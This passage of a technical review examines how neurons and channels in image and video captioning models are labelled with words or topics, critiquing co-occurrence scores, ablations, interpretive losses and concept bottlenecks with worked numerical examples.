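Osaka and colleagues apply the same caution to experiments that cut off a model's access to the image. If accuracy stays the same, the model may still have been using the image, because another pathway may have supplied the information. Some answers can also become correct while others become wrong, leaving the average unchanged.

A trained captioner could easily contain neurons like Neuron B. Such a neuron might carry information about the dog to help with a later word such as "leash". Tanti and colleagues ran their recurrent captioners twice on the same caption, once with the right picture and once with the most dissimilar picture in the test set. The cosine distance between the two runs reached about 0.7 in the layer that combines picture and text, but peaked at around 0.15 in the logits. Distances in different layers aren't strictly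 comparable, but the gap allows for many neurons that respond to the picture and barely affect the next word.

### Dogs on grass

Objects that often appear together are an obvious source of wrong labels. Suppose that in a collection of 1,000 photographs, 100 show dogs, and 70 of those also show grass. Another 90 show grass without a dog. A neuron that responds only to grass is highly active on 160 photographs. The captions mention every dog, but only 30 mention the grass, since people tend to leave out the background.

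The overlap (intersection over union) between the neuron and the word "dog" is 70 / 190, or 0.37. For "grass" it is 30 / 160, or 0.19. The grass neuron therefore gets the label "dog", even though intersection over union is one of the few scores that passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. Pointwise mutual information would rank "grass" higher (2.64 bits against 2.13), but only because it favours rare words, which is also why it ranked "frisbee" above "dog" in the earlier example.

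The 90 photographs of lawns without dogs and the 30 of dogs without lawns reveal the error, because a grass neuron has high activation on all of the first group and none of the second. Some objects rarely appear separately, so the experimenter has to create pictures that show one without the other.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for labelling neurons, tested on image classifiers rather than captioners. A language model proposes a label, an image generator illustrates it, and the neuron's average activation on the generated images becomes the label's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general label, the method keeps the highest-scoring label. To check some of the labels, the researchers took photographs that strongly activated neurons in a ResNet50 scene classifier and instructed an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, to remove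 the labelled object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged.

When the editor removed the volcano from a photograph, the activation of the "volcano" neuron fell to almost zero. The same happened with a "steam train" neuron, and a "barometer" neuron became less active when the editor removed or altered the barometer. These edits give much better evidence than a count because the surroundings stay the same. If a "dog" neuron becomes inactive when the dog is removed but the lawn remains, the lawn alone was not activating it.

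However, the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed unrelated parts of the picture, so someone had to inspect the results. In one case the activation rose after the edit. The edited pictures also sometimes had a different resolution, which seemed to lower activations artificially. A drop can come from the editing rather than the missing object. One way to check would be to have the editor remove something else of similar size from the same photograph. If the "dog" neuron loses as much activation when a bench disappears, the original drop isn't evidence that the neuron tracks dogs. Zaigrajew and colleagues report individual examples instead of an average over many neurons, so it's hard to tell how often their labels would pass the test.

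Even a flawless edit tests only the link from the image to the neuron. Neurons A and B would both fall from 1 to 0 when the dog disappeared. To test neurons in a captioner's decoder, the experimenter would also have to give the model the same preceding words with both pictures, because removing the dog may change the caption.

### Neurons that follow the text

A neuron that responds to the words "a man walking his" may well help produce "dog", but not because of the dog in the picture.

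How often this could happen depends on how strongly the image influences each word. In 2018, Tanti and colleagues found that the image's influence on recurrent captioners peaked at nouns and was weaker late in the caption. It declined even in the merge design, where the recurrent network never receives the image and so cannot forget it. They think this is probably because the next word becomes easier to predict as the caption gets longer. They also concluded that captioners rely on the image far more for objects than for verbs or prepositions. But they inferred this from word positions in nine-word captions, and the same position can hold different parts of speech. The sixth word, for example, was a noun only 52 percent of the time.

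Newer work directly measures how much different types of words depend on visual input, though mostly outside captioning. *From Vision to Language* (2026) studies models that choose between two descriptions of a video. When its experiments cut off selected words' access to the video, nouns were consistently among the most affected. In *Not All Tokens See Equally*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-3B's next-word probabilities with and without the image. On mathematics problems, numbers, geometric terms, verbs and adjectives depended on the image more than function words did. In captions, words for objects in the picture depended on it more than words for objects that weren't there.

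Captioning models still often mention objects that are not in the picture, an error called object hallucination. In *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), 24.8 percent of Qwen3-VL's detailed captions contained at least one such object, as did 31.6 percent of InternVL3.5's and 51.6 percent of LLaVA-1.5's. Hallucinated objects made up 8.0, 8.7 and 15.2 percent of all object mentions, respectively. The counts come from CHAIR, a program that compares the words of a caption with a list of the objects in the picture. It doesn't take context into account, so it may count the colour orange as a fruit.

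Object mentions are more likely to be hallucinations later in a caption. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) divides LLaVA-1.5's captions into successive claims. Hallucinations made up 4.1 percent of object mentions in the first claim, 6.8 percent in the second, 9.7 percent in the third and 17.9 percent from the fourth on. A neuron's label may therefore be accurate for a "dog" mentioned at the start of a caption but not for one mentioned near the end.

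An experimenter can test whether the text is activating a neuron by replacing the photograph with a blank image and feeding the model the same words. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, did this with hallucinated words and a plain grey image. If the model still predicted the word, they attributed the hallucination to language. Similarly, if a neuron's activation after "a man walking his" is as high with the grey image as with the photograph, the dog in the photograph isn't responsible for it.

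The grey image has to replace the real photograph from the beginning. Cutting off the photograph just before "dog" is a weaker test, because the model's stored states for earlier words may already contain information about it, and that information could keep the neuron's activation high. In question answering, Osaka and colleagues found that whether the model had access to the image earlier could change how much it still needed the image, even when the text was identical.

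### Neurons that follow the position

Some signals depend more on how many words came before than on which words they were. Chen and colleagues looked for this in seven methods for detecting hallucinated objects, which use attention patterns, internal representations or output probabilities instead of single neurons. They tested the methods on captions by six open models for 5,000 photographs and measured performance as the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best method averaged 81.3. A baseline that used only a word's position, rating later words as more likely to be hallucinations, scored 79.7.

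The researchers then tested whether the methods depended on position or merely correlated with it. They took objects from the fifth sentence of a caption or later and deleted all the preceding sentences, so the objects appeared earlier. Because this also removed information, they ran a second version that replaced those sentences with uninformative ones. The difference between the two versions isolates the effect of position. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, four of the seven methods relied on position, to varying degrees. Position accounted for about 93 percent of the change in one attention-based score and 98 percent in another. Both attention-based methods performed almost as well when the model received a grey image as with the real one. When Chen and colleagues asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, hallucinations moved towards the start of the caption and both methods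 fell to nearly chance level.

A neuron linked to "dog" could be tracking the word's position instead. Short captions often begin "a dog", "a man" or "a bus", so a neuron that is highly active at the second word of every caption will often be highly active at "dog". Comparing its activation at "dog" with its activation at other nouns in the same position helps separate the two explanations.

Without that comparison, a trend can even reverse. Zohrabi and colleagues measured how much attention LLaVA-1.5 directed at the image when it generated an object's name. Averaged over whole captions, attention was higher for real objects than for hallucinated ones, but at most individual positions it was as high or higher for the hallucinated ones. The averages show the opposite pattern because attention to the image declines along the caption for all objects, and hallucinations tend to come late. This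 is an example of Simpson's paradox, where a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up.

### Neurons that react to a word already written

Other neurons become active only once "dog" is in the caption. They may make later words such as "lies" or "runs" more likely, but not the "dog" that activated them. Counting activations by step identifies these neurons, as long as "dog" is matched to the step that computes its logit. A neuron that is highly active at both that step and the next needs a further test. The experimenter can keep the dog photograph but replace "dog" with "cat" in the caption, then do the reverse with a cat photograph. In both cases, the neuron's activity will depend on the caption if it reacts to written words, or on the picture if it reacts to the animal.

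Repeated words complicate the timing test, because the first "dog" is already in the caption when the model is about to write the second. A neuron that only reacts to the written word may still be highly active then, so its activity appears to come before the word and it passes the test. Captioners also repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones, according to Zohrabi and colleagues, and direct more attention to the image at a first mention than at later ones. Combining all mentions of "dog" would therefore mix first mentions with later ones and give extra weight to photographs where the dog is real. Chen and colleagues scored only the first mention of each object, which would be a sensible rule for neurons too.

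### Neurons that serve several words

A neuron can also help produce "dog" and still have a misleading label, because it helps produce other words too. Suppose neuron D has an activation of 1 on photographs of dogs and of horses, and an output weight of 2 to both "dog" and "horse". Other neurons add 0.5 to the logit of whichever animal is in the photograph. On a dog photograph, "dog" has a logit of 2.5, "horse" has 2 and the rival word still has its fixed logit of 1, so the captioner writes "dog".

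Removing D leaves "dog" with 0.5 and "horse" with 0, so the rival word now scores highest. D makes no difference to the choice between "dog" and "horse", which depends on the other neurons, yet the ablation seems to confirm that D is the dog neuron. If the experimenter had started with horse photographs, the same procedure would have seemed to confirm that D is the horse neuron.

High activation on photographs without a dog shows that D responds to more than dogs, so the experimenter has to look beyond photographs that fit the label. If the collection has many more dogs than horses, the neuron's top images may all show dogs. Photographs from the whole range of high activations are more likely to include a horse. The experimenter should also record how removing D affects many candidate output words, not just "dog".

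The search for a label can itself hide other words a neuron tracks. Zaigrajew and colleagues give the full search record for one neuron in their scene classifier. At the start, "pool table" had the highest score (0.88), followed by "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model then proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the label. Most of its later proposals also concerned weights and bars, including "iron" (0.23), "heavy bar" (0.18) and "weight bar" (0.64). The researchers acknowledge that the search concentrated on the most successful theme, leaving other things the neuron might respond to underexplored.

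At the end, the language model proposed "table-based exercise" to cover both themes, but this label scored 0.66, less than "pool table" alone. The winning label, "weightlifting", does not mention the pool tables.

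## Word-linked channels in a recurrent captioner

In *Rethinking the Form of Latent States in Image Captioning*, Dai, Ye and Lin (2018) made an early attempt to link words to units inside a captioner and test the links. They matched each word to the channel whose activation fell most after the model produced that word, then switched some of these channels off and read the new captions.

### A memory made of maps

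In the *Show and Tell* design, the decoder's memory is a row of numbers with no built-in record of which part of the picture each number concerns. Dai and colleagues replaced the row with a stack of small maps. The version in which they looked for word links has 512 channels, each a grid of 7 × 7 values, and a value near the top left of a grid mostly reflects the top left of the photograph. The image features and the previous word also enter as stacks of maps. At each step, the simplest version of the decoder computes its new state H from the old state, the previous word X and the image features V:

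Hₜ = relu(K_h ∗ Hₜ₋₁ + K_x ∗ Xₜ + K_v ∗ V)

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which computes each position of the new maps from a small neighbourhood (here 3 × 3) in all the channels of the old ones. The relu function sets negative results to zero. Unlike the *Show and Tell* decoder, this one receives the picture at every step.

To choose a word, the decoder averages the 49 values in each channel (mean pooling). A linear output layer turns the resulting 512 averages into logits by the weighted sum described earlier, so every channel feeds the output directly. Because ReLU prevents negative activations, a channel with a positive weight to "dog" can only raise that logit or leave it unchanged. This avoids the problem that negative activations cause in an LSTM.

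The design also works well as a captioner. On CIDEr, which measures similarity to human-written captions, a version with 256 channels scored 0.977, against 0.935 for an LSTM decoder with almost the same number of parameters.

To check that positions in the maps correspond to positions in the picture, Dai and colleagues averaged over only part of each grid. For a photograph of a cat above a book, the normal caption is "a cat laying on top of a book". When they used only the upper half of the grids, the caption mentioned the cat but not the book. When they used only the lower half, it became "a paperback copy novel you knows great". This caption omits the cat, as intended, but it is ungrammatical, so even a well-targeted intervention can disturb the rest of the sentence.

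### Scoring the drop

Dai and colleagues noticed that a channel linked to a noun tends to stay active until the decoder produces the noun, and then becomes less active. They based their association score on this pattern. A channel's level at each step is the sum of its 49 values. For each generated caption that contains the word, they take the channel's average level up to and including the step that produces the word, and subtract its average level over the later steps. The score is the average of these differences over all such captions. They link each word to the channel with the highest score.

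Suppose the decoder produces "dog" at the second step. A channel whose level is 6 at the first two steps and 1 at every later step scores 6 − 1 = 5. A channel that stays at 10 throughout scores 0, even though it is more active at every step, because the score measures only how far the level drops after the word is produced.

One clear advantage over whole-caption counting is that a channel that becomes active only after "dog" is in the caption gets a negative score, so it can't receive the label just by reacting to the written word. Using generated captions is also right, since the aim is to explain the words the model itself produced.

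The score also has weaknesses. It is much higher for channels that are active from the start of the caption than for channels that are active only at the word. In a hypothetical caption where "zebra" is the ninth word, a channel that is at 6 for that step and at 0 otherwise has an average of 0.67 up to the word, so it scores 0.67. A channel that is at 6 for all nine steps and then falls to 0 scores 6, even though both channels have the same activation when the decoder chooses "zebra". The score also ignores proportion, so a fall from 60 to 50 scores higher than a fall from 6 to 0.

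More seriously, the score doesn't compare captions that contain the word with captions that don't. Imagine a channel that behaves the same way on every picture, with levels of 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 over six steps. Wherever the word falls among the first five steps, the score is 6. This channel would beat the dog channel's 5 and become the associated channel for "dog", "bus" and every other word, even though its level depends only on position in the caption. Dai and colleagues' 16 illustrated words have 14 different channels between them, so no single channel of this kind dominates their results, but a milder decline could still inflate some scores. Subtracting the channel's average drop at the same position in captions without the word would remove this effect.

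The formula also has a problem with the last word of a caption, because there are no later words to average over. In one of the illustrated captions, "a man is in a field with a zebra", it gives no value for "zebra" unless the step that produces the stop word counts as a later step. Even then, half of the comparison rests on one measurement. Captions often end in nouns, so this problem is not rare.

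Dai and colleagues also suggest that the drop serves to prevent the decoder from repeating the word. Their examples include the caption "a cat on a tv playing with a tv", so if the mechanism exists, it doesn't always work. Keeping the channel's activation high after the first "tv" and counting repetitions would test the idea, but they don't report such an experiment.

### Nouns, shared channels and channels without words

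Only nouns had strong associations with channels. Dai and colleagues consider this natural because nouns name things that have a location in the picture, and the maps preserve location. The way the score is calculated may also explain part of the result. Most captions contain "a" more than once, so a channel that helps produce "a" has to become active again after the first one, which makes its drop smaller. This wouldn't explain the weak links for verbs, which seldom repeat. The paper gives no scores for individual words, so we can't easily tell how large the difference between nouns and other words was.

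Some nouns share a channel. Channel 66 is the channel associated with "cat", "dog" and "cow", and channel 73 appears with both "man" and "boy". Dai and colleagues point out that some sharing is unavoidable because the vocabulary has more nouns than the decoder has channels, and that nouns sharing a channel tend to name things that look alike. If channel 66 has equal output weights to "cat" and "dog", it has no direct effect on the choice between them, and calling it "the dog channel" would be as misleading as calling neuron D in the previous section "the dog neuron".

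Other channels have no associated word. They may carry abstract information, as Dai and colleagues suggest, or help produce words in ways that a drop in activation doesn't reveal. A channel whose activation stays high throughout every caption about a beach could be important for "sand" and "surfboard" and still score 0 for both.

### Is the activation on the object?

Because each channel is a map, Dai and colleagues could check whether its activation lies on the object that its word names. They enlarged the map to the size of the photograph and compared it with a mask, an outline of the object drawn by a person. Their measure was attention correctness, the share of the map's total that falls inside the object's region. If 40 percent of a channel's activation lies on the dog when the decoder produces "dog", the score is 0.40. Liu, Mao and colleagues designed the measure in *Attention Correctness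 in Neural Image Captioning* (2016) for attention maps, the weights that some captioners use to select parts of the picture for each word.

Over 80 nouns with masks, the associated channels averaged 0.316. The attention maps of a captioner from *Knowing When to Look* (2016) averaged 0.213 in the same test. Both models use a 7 × 7 grid, so resolution doesn't explain the difference. (*Knowing When to Look* gives a localisation accuracy of 0.373 for its own maps, but that figure measures the overlap between two boxes and isn't comparable.)

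Whether 0.316 is high depends on how large the objects are. A map with the same value everywhere scores exactly the object's share of the picture, so an object that fills a third of the photograph gives 0.33 without any localisation. Liu and colleagues reported this baseline for an earlier attention-based captioner, using boxes around the objects in another set of photographs:

| Size of the object's box | Uniform map | Captioner's attention map |
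|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Large | 0.74 | 0.81 |

A score of 0.316 would be excellent for the small objects in this table but worse than a uniform map's score for the medium ones. Dai and colleagues give no baseline for their 80 nouns, but the comparison captioner's score of 0.213 can serve as a rough substitute. If its attention was better than uniform, as it was in every row above, then a uniform map would have scored below 0.213, and the channels did localise their objects to some extent.

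Even so, on average about 68 percent of an associated channel's activation lay outside the mask. This activation affects the word directly, because mean pooling gives all 49 positions equal weight, so activation on the lawn adds as much to the logit of "dog" as equal activation on the dog. About two-thirds of what these channels contributed to their words therefore came from positions outside the object. The surroundings may not have caused that activation, since convolution spreads information and the dog can raise activations some distance away. Editing the dog out of the photograph would help show whether the activation came from the dog or its surroundings.

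### Switching the channel off

A channel could lie perfectly on every dog and still have an output weight of zero to "dog". Dai and colleagues therefore also ran an ablation, which they call deactivation. They took pictures whose generated captions contained the word, set its associated channel to zero at every step, and generated the captions again. In the examples they show, the word disappeared, although the object was still in the picture. Three of the published pairs are:

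| Word | Original caption | Caption with the channel at zero |
|---|---|---|
| "bird" | "a red and red bird perched on a branch" | Begins "a red and green leaf" and goes on to mention fruit |
| "plane" | "a man getting ready to board a plane" | Begins "a man standing" and places him beside a boarding gate |
| "vase" | "a vase filled with pink and yellow flowers" | Begins "a bouquet" and describes red flowers on a table |

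The picture and the weights were the same in both runs, so the intervention must have caused the change. The channel was therefore necessary, in the sense used earlier, for the word on these pictures. Removing one channel was enough, whereas Huang and colleagues had to intervene on hundreds of neurons at once to change GPT-2 XL's answers. This may be because a decoder with 512 channels has less redundancy.

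The examples can't establish that the channel produced the word in particular. In the plane example, the captions first differ at the third word, where one has "getting" and the other "standing", five words before "plane". By the eighth word, the decoder was continuing a different sentence, in which "plane" might have been unlikely even with the channel intact. The bird captions first differ one word before "bird". The vase example is the best evidence of the three because only its captions first differ at the word itself, after an identical "a".

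Setting the channel to zero from the first step also makes the result harder to interpret, because each channel influences all the others through the convolutions. The word "plane" may have disappeared because its logit lost a direct contribution, or because the whole state had changed over the earlier steps. Supplying the original preceding words and zeroing the channel only at the step that produces "plane" would help distinguish these explanations. The choice of zero is less of a concern here than in many networks, since ReLU routinely outputs zeros.

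The larger limitation is that Dai and colleagues show examples but give no success rate. The word may have disappeared from nearly all captions, or only from a minority that they chose as illustrations. They also report no control channels, so nobody can tell how often "bird" would disappear if they switched off another equally active channel. The change from a bird on a branch to a leaf with fruit suggests that switching off a channel can alter much of the caption. They also don't report what happened to "cat" and "cow" when they switched off the "dog" channel, an obvious test of the shared label.

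### The missing comparison

One further test would have needed no new captions. Since the output layer is linear, a channel's direct contribution to a word is its mean activation times its output weight to that word. The association score uses the sum of the 49 values, so the level has to be divided by 49 first. In the following invented case, the decoder produces "dog" at the second step:

| Channel | Levels at steps 1, 2, 3, 4 | Association score | Output weight to "dog" | Direct contribution to "dog" at step 2 |
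|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6, 6, 1, 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 6, 6, 1, 1 | 5 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| R | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 9.8 | 2.0 |

The score doesn't distinguish P from Q, although P adds nothing to the logit, and it ranks R last, although R adds the most. One defence of the score is that R adds 2.0 at every step, so it can't explain why "dog" comes second in the caption instead of fourth, whereas Q's contribution falls to 0.2 after the word is generated. But if R has a value of 10 only on photographs of dogs, it may be the main reason that the caption mentions a dog at all.

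Dai and colleagues don't report how often the highest-scoring channel for a word was also among the largest contributors to it. They could have checked by computing these contributions for every word and channel and comparing them with the contributions to rival words. Close agreement would have provided evidence about the whole vocabulary rather than a handful of examples, at least for direct effects. Measuring effects that pass through other channels would still require ablation.

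There seems to be no published replication of the channel links or the deactivation test. The nearest later work is a master's thesis, *Understanding what a captioning network doesn't know* (Yip, 2019). Yip changed activations in a captioner's image encoder and observed the captions, which neither confirms nor contradicts the results for decoder channels. Yip also inserted small pictures of single objects into photographs, and the resulting captions showed that training had created correlations between words with dissimilar meanings. Such correlations could make the results of a deactivation test misleading. If a captioner has learned that birds go with branches, switching off a channel that responds to branches might also remove "bird" from the caption.

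## Training neurons to match caption topics

Dai and colleagues looked for links between neurons and words in a captioner that was not trained to form them. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information*, instead trained a captioner for short videos with an added loss term that ties neurons to the content of the captions. Their labels are topics, or groups of related words, instead of single words.

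### From descriptions to topics

Dong and colleagues used 1,970 YouTube clips, each with about 40 human-written descriptions, and trained on 1,200 of the clips. They joined all the descriptions of a clip into one document and applied latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical model that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. The model infers the topics by finding words that tend to occur in the same documents. They set the number of topics to 100 and named each topic after its most probable words. The "dog" topic, for example, includes "dog", "tail", "barking", "wagging" and "small".

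Each clip then has a list s of 100 zeros and ones, with a 1 for each topic that occurs in its descriptions. Topics group synonyms together, and they avoid the very long list of almost all zeros that would result from having an entry for every word.

But the grouping makes the labels less precise. The most probable words of one topic are "walking", "walks", "race", "turtle" and "walk", so a neuron with this label might be responding to turtles. A "dog" label also doesn't specify whether the neuron should make "dog", "tail" or "barking" more likely. And because s comes from human descriptions, a 1 for "dog" means people mentioned a dog, whether or not the model's caption does.

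### Adding topics to the loss

The captioner samples 28 frames from each clip and processes them with GoogLeNet, an image classifier whose weights stay fixed. A bidirectional LSTM then combines each frame's features with information from earlier and later frames. The labeled neurons are the outputs of this encoder. To produce each word, the decoder uses a weighted average of their activations over the frames, and the weights can change from word to word.

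During training, a small two-layer network called f also receives these activations, averaged equally over all frames, and predicts the clip's topics. The loss for one clip and caption is

L = −log p(caption | video) + 0.1 × ‖f(v) − s‖²

where v is the list of averaged activations. The first term is the usual next-word loss. The second, the interpretive loss, is the squared error of the topic predictions, summed over the 100 topics. Dong and colleagues chose the weight of 0.1 because it gave the best results on the validation clips.

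The form of f matters too. A large network could combine many neurons in complicated ways, which would make single neurons hard to label. If f instead passed the activations through unchanged, the neurons would have to be copies of the topics, which the researchers expected to make the captions worse.

After training, Dong and colleagues chose the labels with a procedure they call prediction difference maximization. For each training clip and each topic present in it, they set one neuron at a time to zero and computed how much f's output for the topic fell. They then associated the topic with the neuron that caused the largest drop. Over the whole training set, a topic can be associated with several neurons and a neuron with several topics, but they kept only one topic per neuron as its label.

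In an invented example, a clip shows a dog running across a lawn, and there are only three neurons, for the topics "dog", "grass" and "cat". The descriptions mention the dog and the grass, so s is (1, 1, 0). If f outputs 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, the squared error is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.14, which adds 0.014 to the loss. If the decoder gives a probability of 0.5 to each word of "a dog runs on grass" and to the stop word, the caption adds 4.16. The topic term is tiny here, but it would be larger with 100 topics and an f that still predicts them badly.

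Setting each neuron to zero might give these outputs:

| Neuron set to zero | f's output for "dog" | f's output for "grass" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Neuron 1 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Removing neuron 1 lowers the output for "dog" by 0.60, more than removing either of the other two neurons does, so the procedure labels neuron 1 "dog". It labels neuron 2 "grass" because removing that neuron lowers the output for "grass" the most. Neuron 3 gets no label from this clip, and the procedure skips "cat" because no caption mentions a cat.

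### What changed

Dong and colleagues compared this model with a baseline that had the same architecture but no interpretive loss. For randomly chosen topics, they averaged each neuron's activation over the test clips with that topic. The averages peaked sharply at a few neurons in the model trained with the interpretive loss, but not in the baseline. This is decent evidence, from clips not used in training, that the loss concentrated the activity. However, the comparison is only visual, with no score over all 100 topics like those used earlier for co-occurrence.

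The captions did not get worse with the interpretive loss. The model trained with it scored 0.446 on BLEU, compared with 0.416 for the baseline, and 0.297 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to human-written captions, compared with 0.295. The BLEU gain looks meaningful, but each figure appears to come from a single trained model, so we can't tell how much of the gain another training run would reproduce.

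The researchers also tested whether the encoder's features were useful for recognising actions such as diving and horse riding. They froze both encoders, trained a new classifier on top of each, and tested on 800 clips. Accuracy was 91.13 percent with the interpretive loss and 88.50 percent without it, a difference of 21 clips. A third network with the same architecture, trained on the task from random initial weights, reached 90.13 percent. It classified only eight fewer clips correctly than the best network, a gap that could easily be chance. This test concerns the encoder as a whole and involves no captions.

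### The topic predictor doesn't write the captions

The labelling procedure measures how an ablation changes the output of f, which plays no part in writing captions. The decoder writes them using its own weights, which are trained for a different purpose. Like co-occurrence counts, the ablation therefore doesn't provide causal evidence about the captions.

In the example, suppose that removing neuron 1 lowers the decoder's logit for "dog" by 0.1, while removing neuron 3 lowers it by 2.0. Neuron 1 still gets the "dog" label because f depends on it, even though the word in the caption depends mostly on neuron 3. This can happen because the interpretive loss rewards neurons from which f can predict topics, and the caption loss rewards good captions, but neither requires the decoder to use the same neurons as f.

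The label doesn't show that the dog causes the activation either. If dogs and grass often appear together, f can predict the "dog" topic from a neuron that responds to grass.

A decoder that correctly outputs "dog" may not be using neuron 1, even if the interpretive loss has trained that neuron to respond to dogs. The loss has no penalty for other neurons that carry the same information, and a peak in the average activations doesn't show that they carry none. Ten neurons with small but consistent differences in activation between dog clips and other clips could give the decoder enough information to output "dog". The decoder would have to use neuron 1 only if that neuron held all the information about dogs and the decoder wasn't predicting the word from the preceding ones.

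The survey *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) classes the method as "explanation association", its term for joint training that associates a network's inputs or internal features with concepts people can understand. "Association" describes the result well. But the survey also counts the method among "intrinsic" explanations, which come from the network's design. That label is harder to justify when the caption doesn't have to depend on the neurons that f uses.

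### Correcting captions through the neurons

Dong and colleagues ran one experiment that involved the decoder. When a caption missed something important, a person supplied the missing topic. For each neuron associated with that topic, the researchers set a target by adding its average activation on training clips with the topic to its activation on the captioned clip. If a "dog" neuron was at 0.1 on the clip and averaged 0.9 on dog clips, its target was 1.0. They then retrained the encoder to produce the target activations from the clip, penalizing large changes to its weights.

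They tried this on 20 test clips with inaccurate captions, retraining on the first half of each clip and testing on the second. For 17 of the clips, the caption of the second half improved and included the missing topic. One example is a polar bear that the original caption left out. Overall caption quality stayed about the same, with a BLEU score of 0.449 and a METEOR score of 0.298 after all the corrections.

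This is the best evidence in the paper that the labelled neurons can affect captions. The correction changed only the encoder, so any new words had to come from its activations acting on the unchanged decoder. General damage to the network is unlikely to have produced the right animal. The retraining targets also kept all the other neurons at their original values on the first half. If the encoder had matched those targets exactly, the labelled neurons would account for the whole change on that half.

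However, Dong and colleagues don't report how closely the encoder matched the targets, or what the other neurons did on the second half, where the captions were tested. They also don't report captions from the raised activations alone, before retraining, a simpler test that would have shown whether the neurons were enough by themselves. Because the procedure raises all the neurons associated with a topic together, it can't support a label for any single neuron.

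The experiment also lacks control neurons. A demanding control would raise an equal number of unlabelled neurons to their own averages on polar bear clips. If "polar bear" then appeared just as often, many neurons would carry the topic and the labelled ones would not be special. Even with this control, the experiment would show only that raising the labelled neurons can add a missing topic to a caption, not that the model depends on them when it gets a caption right.

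### Running the search on the decoder

The simplest way to close the gap is to repeat the labelling procedure using the decoder's output instead of f's. An experimenter would take test clips for which the model writes "dog", keep all weights fixed and supply the same preceding words. They would then change one neuron at a time in all 28 frames and record the logit of "dog" relative to rival words. They could set the neuron to zero or to its activation on a similar clip without a dog, which is a more natural value.

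If the labels are faithful, the neurons that matter most to f's "dog" output should also matter most to the decoder's "dog" logit, and they should matter more than control neurons with similar activity. Results for all 100 topics would be much more informative than a few examples. The experimenter should also test "tail" and "barking" separately, since the label covers them too.

In this captioner, the weighted average of the encoder's activations goes directly to the output layer, together with the decoder's state and the previous word. Each neuron's direct contribution to the logit of "dog" can therefore be calculated from its output weight without an ablation, as in Dai and colleagues' captioner. Measuring its indirect effects, through the decoder's state and the weights on the frames, would still require an intervention.

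The same comparison could show whether the interpretive loss makes labels more faithful. The experimenter would freeze the baseline captioner, train a new f on its activations and label its neurons in the same way. If f and the decoder agreed no better in the model with the interpretive loss than in the baseline, the loss would have made the neurons match topics more closely without making their labels more faithful.

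### Making the labelled units the only route

Another solution is to design the network so that it computes its output only from the labelled units. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) did this for classifiers in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their networks first predict concepts that people have chosen, such as wing colour or the presence of a bone spur, and then use only those concepts to predict a bird species or the severity of arthritis. A user can change a concept's value and see how this affects the final prediction.

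Koh and colleagues contrast this with networks that predict concepts only as an extra training task, where changing a concept prediction doesn't affect the main output. Likewise, setting the "dog" value in the output of Dong and colleagues' f to zero doesn't change the caption. The labelled neurons come before f and can affect both its output and the caption, but nothing guarantees that they do.

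The bird results also show why better captions are weak evidence that the decoder uses the labelled neurons. The standard network misclassified 17.5 percent of birds, and a bottleneck trained on concepts and species together misclassified 19.9 percent. Adding concept prediction to the standard network as an extra task lowered its error to 16.2 percent, although its species predictions did not have to go through the concepts. An extra loss can therefore improve a network's features in general, which may also explain the BLEU gain in the video captioner.

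Dong and colleagues considered an f that passes the activations through unchanged. This would have created a bottleneck, with each neuron trained to equal one topic and the decoder receiving information about the video only through those neurons. They avoided this to protect caption quality. Their concern had some basis, since 100 topics are not enough to specify a sentence; for example, "dog" and "man" don't determine who is chasing whom.

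In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built a bottleneck classifier for restaurant and shop reviews, whose predictions go through units for concepts such as "overpriced". When they removed that unit, the predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79 percent of these reviews described something as overpriced. It would help to know the percentage among all negative reviews, but the test at least measures the output that the label is supposed to explain.

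### Labelled units that carry something else

Even a bottleneck doesn't guarantee that a unit carries only what its label names. Any other information in the unit is called leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained one network to output the probability that a digit is a 4 and the probability that it is a 5. A second network had to decide from these two numbers alone whether the digit was odd or even. The images contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer to both concept questions was always no. The second network should therefore have been right 50 percent of the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

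This works because the probabilities are not exactly zero. An image that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability of being a 4 than one that looks nothing like a 4, and these small differences carry information about the digit's shape. The first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task began, so it was not trained to pass on this information. The exact activation of a "dog" neuron could similarly carry information about lawns or leashes, which the decoder could use.

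Leakage can be stronger when both parts train together, as they do in the video captioner. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the correct answer depended on three independent concepts, but the bottleneck had units for only two. Someone who knew the true values of those two concepts could score at most 0.875 (area under the ROC curve), but the network scored 0.999. Its two units had also encoded information about the third concept, and each predicted it with a score of about 0.75. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the spare unit didn't consistently learn it.

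*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the concepts of a trained bottleneck did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. A unit can therefore predict its concept accurately without responding to the object or feature the concept names.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual training makes each unit predict its concept but does not penalize it for carrying other information. A unit could even encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss. They add a term that pulls each unit towards a value determined by its concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the value is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A "dog" unit would then be near 3 on every clip with a dog, whatever the breed or background, which leaves little variation to carry other information.

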